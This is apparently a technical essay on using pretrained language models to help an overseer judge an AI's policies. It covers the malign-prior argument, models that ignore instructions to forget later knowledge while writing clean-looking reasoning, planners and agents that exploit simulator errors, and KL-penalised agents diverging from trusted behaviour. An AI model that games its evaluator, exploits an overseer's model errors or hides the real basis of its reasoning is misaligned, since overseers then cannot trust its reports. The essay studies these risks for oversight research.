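*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that even a prior as broad as Solomonoff's is not guaranteed to handle actions and responses correctly by itself. The paper starts from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under a universal mixture of environments. Each environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and does not predict them, so an action never changes the environments' weights, although the response to it does.

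Wyeth and Hutter replace this mixture with a single universal distribution over the whole record of actions and observations, which is closer to what a language model learns from transcripts. Every hypothesis now predicts actions as well as observations, and hypotheses that predicted the actions successfully gain weight. They test this distribution on a very simple environment that copies each of the agent's actions back as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns the pattern. Its probability for the next copy falls below some fixed level less than 1 again and again, however long the copying continues, so its probability for the entire run of correct copies shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

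The result depends on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program could generate, in order to cause trouble. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent using this predictor would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Neural networks always produce probabilities that sum to one, so this second result is closer to them in that respect. But it applies to an exact universal predictor, and the case of random environments is still open. Suwandi notes that training a model on whole transcripts does not by itself establish that it approximates a mixture of environments.

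### Which decision theory does the model imply?

Treating an action as evidence is not always a mistake. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that evidential and causal decision theory differ only in whether they treat an action as evidence about the hidden state of the world. Evidential theory uses $P(\theta\mid a)$ and causal theory uses $P(\theta)$, as in the two formulas for the boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also distinguishes choosing an action given what the agent has observed from choosing a decision rule without using those observations.

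| Quantity to maximise | Decision theory | Data that would supply the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{action, observations}]$ | Evidential | Records of what similar agents did |
| $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\text{action}),\text{observations}]$ | Causal | Experiments that assign actions at random |
| $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{rule}]$ | Updateless evidential | Records that include the agents' rules |
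| $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\text{rule})]$ | Updateless causal | Experiments that assign rules at random |
| $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\text{rule})]$, where the change affects every copy of the rule | Functional | No known method |

An overseer who puts a policy in a model's context and reads the outcome probabilities is using updateless evidential decision theory. Demski's formula for policy approval uses the same theory, though Demski allows a causal version for people who reason causally. MacDermott and colleagues think the evidential version is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs only ordinary records and the two seem to disagree only on disputed problems.

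One of those problems, from Everitt and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. A parasite makes people want to pet cats, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence notices that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. A language model could make the same kind of inference from a policy in its prompt, since cautious policies may be more common in texts about safe situations.

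Simulating the policy one action at a time avoids this inference but fails in Omega's game. In Suwandi's formula, the world's response depends only on what has happened so far. If the coin lands heads, the agent has not acted yet, so nothing in the simulator's input shows whether the agent would have paid on tails. The simulator therefore gives the $10,000 the same probability under both policies. Paying then looks like a pure loss, and the overseer rejects it for any $q$ above zero. To handle this case correctly, the simulator needs the policy itself as input, as well as the actions.

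A possible solution is to include the policy in the context, along with a statement that someone picked it at random from a list. A random choice gives no evidence about parasites or where a prize is, but Omega can still read the policy and respond to it. If other copies of the AI will run the same policy, the context should include that too. Otherwise the model might predict that a copy will cooperate regardless of how the AI treats it. This imitates the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe for updateless causal theory, without anyone carrying it out. The forecasts would be right only if the model had learned how random assignment affects the correlations in its training data.

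## How much should the prior used for approval already know?

An overseer can keep the result of Omega's coin toss out of the prompt, but a pretrained model's weights also contain a great deal of knowledge. Some of this knowledge is necessary, because a prior with no information about our world can favour policies that sacrifice our world to benefit simpler worlds. But knowledge can also remove the uncertainty that made a policy worth approving, as it would if the weights already contained the result of the toss.

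### Bargains with simpler worlds

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski describes a way for an AI to be "too updateless". The AI chooses its policy by expected value under Solomonoff's prior, which contains nothing specific to Earth. Some very different world may have a shorter description than ours and therefore a higher prior weight. If Omegas live there, they might offer the AI a bargain in which it promotes alien values in most worlds, including ours, and they promote human values in theirs.

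Suppose the Omegas' world has a description 20 bits shorter than ours, which makes its weight about a million times as large. Suppose also that the bargain would cost humans everything of value on Earth, which we can call one unit, and would gain them a thousandth of a unit in the other world. If Earth's weight is $w$, the bargain has an expected value of

$$2^{20}w\times 0.001-w\times 1\approx 1{,}048w,$$

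so the AI accepts. An ordinary Bayesian on Earth would refuse, because everything it has observed shows that it is not in the Omegas' world. The updateless AI has made the same observations, but it still weighs the two worlds as it did before making any.

Demski thinks some strange worlds plausibly outweigh ours, but does not think this particular bargain is likely. An AI that used human probabilities would accept such a bargain only if humans approved of it.

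### The malign-prior argument

In 2016, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior has a related problem even when people use it only for prediction. Some of the short programs in it may contain intelligent beings who try to influence what it predicts, which would make the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A short program can therefore simulate a whole universe for as long as it takes intelligent life to appear.
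2. Some of the beings in such a universe realise that its laws are simple, and that what they do therefore affects the prior.
3. They look for people in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions, and simulate those people's circumstances.
4. At some place in their universe that a short program could read from, they write out the data those people observe. When an important decision approaches, they write whatever will lead to the outcome they want.

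A program like this could have much weight because it describes a different universe and locates a signal that the inhabitants made as easy to find as they could. The obvious program for predicting a camera on Earth has to describe our universe and locate the camera in it. Xu estimates that a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, might take only 16 bytes to specify, including its starting state and the place to read from. Allowing for error, Xu puts the range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations leading up to an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes, so the description of the universe would be a very small part of any program that reproduced them.

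The beings also gain by being selective. Xu guesses that they would care about only one decision in a thousand, and only about the one universe in a million to one in a billion whose version of the prior favours the beings' own universe. Concentrating on these cases gains them a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or about 30 to 40 bits of program length.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then cheats need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to cheat. It contains simple laws that give rise to beings, and those beings form the plan to cheat on their own.

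A commenter raised a harder objection to Christiano's later restatement of the argument, in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. The beings never learn which part of their universe the program reads as output, so the commenter argued that their guesses could be no better than chance, however intelligent they were. Christiano replied that they can ignore the many outputs nobody could control and control many of the others at once, for instance by building a quadrillion cameras or arranging matter in star-sized clumps. A particular camera on Earth is also an obscure place to read from. This seems a good answer to the claim that effort gains the beings nothing, but nobody knows how to calculate the proportions the argument depends on.

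Another objection is that the beings live inside a computable program, so they cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can study only people who use computable approximations. A practical approximation favours fast programs, since its users cannot wait for a universe to run. It would therefore give little weight to the program the beings live in, so on this view they can influence only the exact prior, which nobody uses.

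Defenders reply that a program can manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which expert the government will trust without building a copy of the government. The example makes it believable that a program could influence a process without fully simulating it, but it does not explain why a practical approximation would give weight to such slow programs.

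Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's prior does not assume that its data come from the sensors of something that makes predictions. They could as easily come from inside a star. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to pick out a decision-maker on a particular planet, while a hypothesis involving beings who care only about decision-makers can omit much of this information. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether those extra bits outnumber the bits needed to describe the beings' universe.

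But the argument also requires the beings to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have plenty of computing power, care about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Their hypothesis loses weight over time as important moments pass without interference. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

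### Which steps apply to a trained network?

The early steps do not apply to a trained network. It performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot simulate a universe until life evolves. Training also does not weight hypotheses by program length, except to the extent that short programs are more common in the data.

The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that whether a network shares the problem with Solomonoff's prior depends on how much computation it reuses. Very large convolutional networks, which apply the same weights in many places and could run the Game of Life, would have the problem. Networks that never reuse a weight are probably safe, because each step of a computation would need its own correctly set parameters. Transformers are somewhere in between, because they usually have different weights in each layer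 but reuse them at every position in the text, and they can extend a computation by writing out intermediate reasoning.

However, the conclusion may hold without the steps about short programs. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that any predictor that reasons about simulations could have the problem. In his example, humans ask an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether their President would later approve more of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. The Oracle reasons that simulations of Oracles at such moments take few resources to run and are probably numerous, so it is probably in one. It concludes that the simulators are likely to share the aliens' values and to make the simulated President approve of surrender. It therefore predicts more approval for surrender, and humanity gives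 up territory even though it would have won the war.

A language model could in principle reason this way, since its training data include discussions of the simulation argument. Matolcsi doubts that this will matter soon, because truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. Christiano's more ordinary complaint, in *Better priors as a safety problem*, is that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse.

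Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was asking for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose the Oracle assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation where one unit of value is at stake, and 0.1% to being in the real world, where a million units are at stake. If surrender is the right choice in the simulation and war is right in reality, surrender has a 99.9% chance of approval but an expected value of about 1, compared with 1,000 for war.

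This is a reason to have a model forecast outcomes rather than forecast the overseer's verdict, because the overseer's utilities can then reflect how much is at stake in each world. Forecasting outcomes does not fully solve the problem. According to the post on benign induction, outsiders could exploit any error in how the overseer measures importance. Forecasting outcomes also does not block the Omegas' bargain, which offers something of value in a world with more weight.

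### A digit of pi that only the AI knows

Demski also considers an AI whose prior contains too much. It starts with the first million digits of pi in memory, while the human it serves knows at most a hundred. Omega plays the same game as before but uses one of the later digits instead of the coin. For example, it might ask for $100 if the digit is odd. The digit is odd.

Demski's value learner is updateless, like the policy-approval agent, so the two differ only in which prior they use. The value learner's prior already makes it certain that Omega will ask for money, so paying has an expected value of −$100 and it refuses. The policy-approval agent uses the human's probability of 1/2, which gives paying an expected value of +$4,950, so it pays. If Omega approached the human instead, the value learner might try to stop the human from playing.

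Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a helpful AI should step in like this if it knows its owner will lose money. Shah also found it odd that people would refuse to pay if they knew the digit themselves, but would not want their AI to act on the digit if they knew the AI knew it.

Demski replied that the case for paying requires both the human and Omega to be uncertain about the digit. A human whose prior already predicted Omega's request would have no reason to pay. According to the previous section's calculation, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of being asked is below about 0.990. Someone who suspects that Omega picks digits it knows to be odd should assign a higher probability than that and refuse.

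Unlike in the lottery example, trusting the AI's knowledge does not change the answer. There, an owner who trusts the AI approves of the rule "buy when you are sure of the numbers". The corresponding rule here would be "refuse when you are sure the digit is odd". But Omega can predict that an AI with this rule would never pay, so it would give the AI nothing if the digit were even. To someone who doesn't know the digit, this rule is worth nothing and always paying is worth $4,950.

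Shah was not convinced that anyone should pay Omega, so Demski offered a different problem. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the money inside, and $10 otherwise. Omega's reasoning is simple enough that the AI's initial database contains a proof of what is in the box.

| Problem | Value learner, using the AI's prior | Policy approval, using the human's prior |
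|---|---|---|
| Digit of pi | Refuses, because paying looks like a certain loss of $100 | Pays, because paying is worth $4,950 on average |
| Box | Takes everything and gets $10 | May take half and get $500 |

(Demski's comment has the policy-approval agent taking everything, which must be a slip, as Shah noticed.)

Shah answered that a proof of Omega's prediction is also a proof of what the AI will do, which leaves the AI nothing to decide. Without that proof in its prior, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 too. Demski replied that the AI may not recognise the connection, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI would then know the prediction but not its own choice, and could no longer treat the two as correlated.

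They agreed that the trouble comes from having the proof in the prior, but it is hard to remove one theorem and keep everything else. Demski calls this the problem of finding a "thin" prior. Removing enough knowledge solves almost any decision problem of this kind, but an agent that has lost too much can no longer work out what its policies would lead to. Demski proposes using the human's prior, which would also avoid the unsolved problem of how to be updateless about mathematics in general.

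### Where pretrained models fall

Pretrained models know enough about Earth that simpler worlds should have little influence on their forecasts. They also know a lot of mathematics, and history up to their training cutoff. But nobody chose the limits of this knowledge with policy approval in mind. Whether a model has memorised a digit of pi presumably depends on how many web pages print it, so the model might approve of paying Omega when the offer depends on the fifty-millionth digit but not when it depends on the fiftieth.

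Even the date when a model's training data ends is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that a model has seen nothing later. The actual cutoff may be a few months after the stated one. System prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's text, can add still more recent information.

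An overseer could try to withhold knowledge by telling the model to ignore it, removing it from the training data, or training only on text from before a certain date. Removing a fact does not help if the model can work it out again. Mathematicians could calculate digits of pi long before 1900, so a capable enough model trained only on books from before then could too. Date limits are useful for withholding the results of later elections and coin tosses, but not the consequences of mathematics the model already knows.

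### Telling a model to forget

Researchers who test forecasting want to use past events as test questions, so they have tried the simplest method, which is prompting. A typical prompt from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells the model that its memory ends on a certain date and that it must assume it never learned anything later, even if it feels familiar.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* on nine models, now superseded, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They used about 470 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, since they would have been guessing on both.

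The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It worked much better for business questions (91%) than for politics and geopolitics (33%), perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

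The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. When told to reason step by step, the models avoided mentioning later events in about 98% of cases, but their forecasts were still too good. The models trained specifically to reason had the cleanest explanations and the largest gaps. An overseer therefore can't confirm by reading a model's reasoning that the model has set its knowledge aside. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often relied on later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff, in tasks that ranged from predicting stocks to writing about Wikipedia events.

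Whether partial forgetting is good enough for policy approval depends on the stakes. Suppose a model has read that Omega's coin landed tails, and an instruction to forget this lowers its probability of tails from 1 to only 0.75, instead of 0.5. With the original prize of $10,000, the model estimates that paying is worth $2,425, so the overseer still approves it. With a prize of $150, paying should be worth $25, but the model estimates −$37.50, so the overseer rejects it.

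### Training only on older text

The more reliable method is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. Several groups have done this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models of pre-1918 Polish and surveys the earlier work. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so economists can test forecasts using a model that hasn't read about the outcomes. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

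*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of the historical models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The model would be poorly suited to evaluating policies for an AI system, at least without a long explanation of what has happened since 1930.

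Keeping later text out of the training data is also harder than it sounds. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and modern editors' credits from the scanned books, but the model could still describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to long-running series whose library records gave only the year of the first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter. They also note that talkie correctly named the US president of 1936.

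To measure leakage, they asked several models about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. The strict score counts answers that give the right year and some correct information not in the question. The lenient score doesn't require the year.

| Model (after instruction tuning) | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict / lenient | Later events, strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
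| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The leakage rates are low, but these models also recall few of the events in their training data. A model that can describe one in five earlier events might have read about many more later events than it can describe. The test also can't detect subtler leaks, such as modern social values.

Later training can reintroduce modern knowledge, because developers usually write the example answers or generate them with a current model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the date limit to both stages, counting an item as seen if it appears in either the pretraining text or the instruction data. Luo and colleagues went further and built every example answer from the words of a historical passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

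The main drawback of an early cutoff is lower ability. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right and talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 77.4%. Modern wording explains some of the difference between old and new models. On a separate test of common sense, rewriting the questions in the style of the 1800s raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%. More recent cutoffs leave far more text to train on. Malamud, Kelly and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens filtered by date, and substantially narrowed the gap with unrestricted models (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026).

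Adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it. An overseer could therefore start with a model whose training data end early and put the necessary later facts in its context. The overseer would then have deliberately chosen much of the boundary of what the model knows, although the choice of facts would also affect the forecasts.

### Why the prompt is part of the standpoint

A predictor treats everything in its context as evidence about what kind of text it is reading, so changing the prompt changes the weight it gives to each kind, even if the new words contain no facts about the outcome.

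Suppose a model finds two kinds of document plausible after reading the rules of Omega's game. One is a textbook exercise, in which tails has a probability of 0.5. The other is a story about someone whom Omega asks for money, in which tails has a probability of 0.999. If the model gives them equal weight, its probability of tails is about 0.75 and paying is worth about $2,430. If the overseer then keeps the rules the same but rewrites the prompt in a more dramatic style, one 99 times as common in stories as in exercises, the probability of tails rises to 0.994. Paying is then worth about −$39, so the overseer rejects it.

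A date alone can have this kind of effect. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The version of ChronoGPT with training data up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes it could not have seen. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' expectations about dates and eras. Six of seven modern models did better than a set of ChronoGPT models that had never seen the answers, so those six were evidently remembering as well.

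An instruction to ignore everything after 2022 is also evidence, because whoever wrote it almost certainly knows about later events. The natural continuation is what people write when they pretend not to know what happened, which may differ from what they wrote before it happened. Even a perfect predictor of human text could therefore fail to reproduce an earlier state of knowledge when told to.

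Fixing the context therefore includes fixing the system prompt, any stated date and the exact wording. Ideally, the overseer should do this before seeing any verdicts, since they could otherwise keep rewording the prompt until the model favoured a particular policy. It also helps to check how much the wording affects the verdicts. In another part of their study, Arunkumar and colleagues asked a model each question in three ways and discarded the answers if they conflicted.

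### Why lock in one state of a learner?

The doubt Demski raised in the exchange with Dai about locking in any state of belief forever also applies to learning algorithms. Demski's example is a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Stopping it after some finite time gives an updateless agent a definite prior, but that prior may not contain anything worth keeping.

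A pretrained model is also a learner whose training someone stopped at a certain point, usually because of cost. ChronoGPT comes in 26 yearly versions, and decision theory gives no reason to prefer the 2011 version to the 2015 one. A fixed model could approve a policy of consulting later models, much as a person can approve of relying on an algorithm they trust. But the weight given to the later models would then depend on the earlier model's estimate of their reliability, which might be wrong.

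The overseer could instead switch to a newer model every year. This would keep the forecasts up to date, but it would bring back the inconsistency that updateless decision theory was meant to remove. Using one model, the overseer might approve of paying Omega before the coin toss, then reject it using the next model because that model's training data included the result.

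## Does a small average prediction error keep policy judgments reliable?

Any model an overseer commits to will make different predictions from the ideal mixture it approximates. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the trained model, and suppose that the amortization gap for a whole sequence, $D_{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, is at most $\eta$ bits.

A gap of 0.01 bits would be excellent, about what the best small networks achieved on coin flips. But a small gap only guarantees good predictions on average over the training distribution. An overseer needs good predictions for particular policies, including some that lead to situations that are very rare in the training data. The guarantee weakens quickly in those situations, and searching for the best-scoring policy makes the problem worse.

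### How an average can hide ten thousand bad predictions

Li and Teng work out how unevenly the error can fall. If we average over sources in proportion to their prior weights, using $\rho$ in place of $\xi$ adds at most $\eta$ bits of log loss. For a single source $\mu$ with prior weight $w$, the guarantee is much weaker:

$$D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

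The factor in front is about 1.58. The logarithm is the familiar term for not knowing the source, and $\eta/w$ is the term for imperfect training. For a source of weight $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, and a gap of 0.01 bits, the logarithm is 20 and $\eta/w$ is about 10,500.

This bound is nearly tight, because one can build a predictor that does almost as badly as it allows. Suppose one source always prints the same sequence of bits, and no other source in the mixture ever produces the opening of that sequence. The mixture then gives that opening a probability of $2^{-20}$. The bad predictor copies the ideal mixture, except that it replaces the 10,485 predictions after this opening with 50/50 guesses.

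The opening occurs in about one in a million sequences from the training distribution. Each spoiled prediction then adds one bit of loss, so the expected gap per sequence is $10{,}485\times2^{-20}$, just under 0.01 bits. When the source itself generates the data, the opening always occurs. The ideal mixture would have identified the source by then and would predict the rest perfectly, but the altered copy loses one bit on each of the next 10,485 symbols.

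Solomonoff's prior gives a source a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the penalty is of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit in a source's description doubles the possible penalty. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable sources can incur a penalty of this size.

An overseer may also care about a different mix of sources from the one in training. Suppose that the new weights make no source more than $C$ times as common as before. The model's average log loss then exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the new weights by at most

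$$\frac{e}{e-1}\big(\log_2 C+C\eta\big).$$

With $C=100$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 12 bits. Most of it comes from $\log_2 C$, which even an exact mixture could lose by starting from the old weights. With $C=2^{20}$, the new mix can consist entirely of the one-in-a-million source. The bound is then about 16,600 bits, nearly all from imperfect training.

These numbers overstate the danger for someone who judges policies from a prior, because a rare world also has little weight in the expected value. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, being completely wrong about what follows an opening of probability $2^{-20}$ changes a policy's expected value by at most a millionth. The exception is a rare world where far more is at stake than anywhere else, for example because the policy causes a catastrophe there. If utilities are rescaled so that the catastrophe fits between 0 and 1, all other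 outcomes fall within a tiny part of the range, and an error of a millionth may change how the policy is judged.

### Rare actions in rare worlds

The policy itself also affects which predictions matter. Suwandi studies a model that learns from records of agents following one policy, $\beta$, and then has to evaluate another policy, $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}(h,a)$ be the probability, under the ideal mixture, that an agent following $\pi$ reaches the history $h$ and then takes action $a$. The coverage coefficient is

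$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{h,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(h,a)}{d^{\beta}(h,a)}.$$

If agents in the data took some action 1% of the time and $\pi$ always takes it, $\kappa_\pi$ is 100. The gap on episodes that follow $\pi$ can then reach $\kappa_\pi\eta$, which is one bit when $\eta$ is 0.01 bits. If $\pi$ ever does something that never appears in the data, $\kappa_\pi$ is infinite.

The effects of a rare action and a rare world can multiply. Suppose the action appears in 1% of episodes and the world has a prior weight of one in 1,000. The two then occur together in only one in 100,000 episodes, and the model's error in those episodes can reach $100{,}000\,\eta$, or 1,000 bits.

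Whether the two factors multiply depends on what the agent has observed. If its observations are equally likely in every world, the model makes the same prediction for all the worlds. The common worlds provide plenty of data for that prediction, so the factor is only 100. Once the observations reveal which world the agent is in, both factors apply, even if the agent took the rare action before finding out. Suwandi proves that the full product is sometimes unavoidable, again for infinitely many computable worlds in a universal mixture.

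### How wrong can a policy's value be?

An infinite coverage coefficient would seem to make any guarantee impossible, but a policy may enter unfamiliar territory only occasionally. Suwandi therefore picks a tolerance $c$ and counts a branch as poorly covered if $\pi$ visits it more than $c$ times as often as the data do. Let $\delta_\pi(c)$ be the chance that an agent following $\pi$ ever enters such a branch. If outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, the policy's value under the model differs from its value under the ideal mixture by at most

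$$\delta_\pi(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}.$$

The next table applies this to Omega's game, where payoffs run from a loss of $100 to a gain of $10,000, a range of $10,100. The gap is again 0.01 bits, and the chances of entering a poorly covered branch are invented.

| Tolerance $c$ | Chance of a poorly covered branch | Square-root term | Largest possible error | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
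| 10 | 5% | 0.186 | 0.236 | $2,385 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.589 | 0.599 | $6,047 |

The bound holds for every $c$, so the overseer can use whichever value gives the smallest error. With $c=10$, the model could undervalue paying by $2,385 and overvalue refusing by the same amount. Paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, so the model would still value it $180 higher. If Omega paid only $150, the possible error would be about $59 for each policy, but paying would be worth only $25 more than refusing, so the model could easily rank them in the wrong order.

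The bound needs both terms. If a policy has a 5% chance of doing something absent from the data, the model's estimate of its value can be off by 0.05 even when $\eta$ is zero. Halving the square-root term requires shrinking the gap to a quarter of its size.

The guarantee is strongest before the agent has observed anything. After a history that had probability $p$ in training, the gap for the rest of the episode can be as large as $\eta/p$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 bits and coverage is perfect, the bound on the value error exceeds 1, and so becomes useless, after any observation rarer than about one in 290. This is a practical reason to approve whole policies in advance, separate from the arguments about Omega.

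### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

So far $\pi$ has been a given policy. When an overseer instead uses a model to choose the best of many policies, a policy can rank first either because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Suppose that every candidate is really worth 0.5 and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.58 among 10 candidates, 0.66 among 1,000, and 0.74 among a million, and all of the excess over 0.5 is error.

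One of Suwandi's examples shows that a very small average prediction error can mislead a planner. Agents in the training data make 20 random choices between two actions. Choosing the first action all 20 times succeeds a quarter of the time, and every other sequence succeeds half the time. A model predicts everything correctly except that it gives the first-action-only sequence a success rate of three quarters. Because that sequence appears in only about one in a million episodes, the model's average error is less than a millionth of a bit per episode. But a planner that uses the model to compare all the sequences will always pick that one, which is actually the worst.

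Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how longer planning affects success when the planner relies on a model that predicts how a simulated scene will change as an agent acts. In one task, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on those the model rates best. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds they solved only 39%, although the model had kept predicting better results up to that point, and after 60 they solved 28%. The paper covers 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

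On the door task, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones only about as well as chance. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data raised its success rate only to 52%, and made it slightly worse on two other tasks, because the model can still mispredict a sequence of actions that are each within that range.

These are small models of simple physical scenes, but language models used as simulators have a similar weakness. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents through conversations with users played by a language model. When the simulated users replied predictably, the agents earned higher rewards by exploiting the simulator's quirks but got worse at the real task. Agents trained with more varied replies were more robust when a different model played the user.

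### Policies that nobody has tried

The policies an overseer most needs help with are likely to be poorly covered in the training data. People rarely have their behaviour predicted almost perfectly by someone who then rewards them for what they would have done. The training data on such cases is largely thought experiments, in which the writer stipulates what the predictor does and then argues about the right choice. That may be enough for a model to do the arithmetic for Omega's game, but it is much weaker evidence about how real institutions, or other AI systems, would respond to an AI whose policy they could inspect.

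Read literally, the theorems offer almost no reassurance here. Suwandi defines coverage over complete histories, and nearly any detailed record of a new AI system at work would be a history no one has seen before. The coverage coefficient is then infinite and $\delta_\pi(c)$ is close to 1. If a model still forecasts well, it does so by generalising from similar cases, which these theorems do not address.

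Even with a gap of zero, an overseer can wrongly reject a good policy. In another of Suwandi's examples, the data contain only a safe action that pays off half the time. The model predicts this perfectly, but it gives an untried action a 10% chance of paying off when the true chance is 90%.

### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty or quantilization is meant to keep an AI close to ordinary human behaviour, but both usually rely on a model that imitates people, because nobody has the actual distribution of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI kept close to such a model can still act in ways people would not.

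Suppose that trusted people would never take a certain harmful action, but that the imitator, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer could then take the action occasionally, and an agent under a KL penalty could take it every time while diverging from the imitator by about 13.3 bits. Both would stay fairly close to the imitator, but their KL divergence from the trusted people would be infinite because those people never take the action. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to what people do, but it has much less effect on the small probabilities of things people never do.

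Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal Bayesian imitator the problem is systematic. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any hypothesis in the mixture about how the trusted people behave, and pick an event $E$ that has not happened yet.
2. Construct a second hypothesis, under which people behave in the same way until $E$ happens and from then on maximise the agent's utility function $U$.
3. Both hypotheses fit all the past data equally well, so no amount of data collected before $E$ can favour one over the other.
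4. The second hypothesis has a longer program, but only by about $\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(u)+d$ bits. Here $u$ is a number that tells the maximiser what score is good enough, and $d$ is a constant.
5. The mixture therefore gives the maximising behaviour a share of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ once $E$ happens. An agent that waits for $E$ and then switches to it pays at most $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it continues.

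More data would help if it used up the simple events that have never happened before, but it does so extremely slowly. There will always be another such event, such as the first day of a new decade. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student in a conversation. They then trained the teacher, rewarding it whenever another model rated the student's reply as positive. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation.

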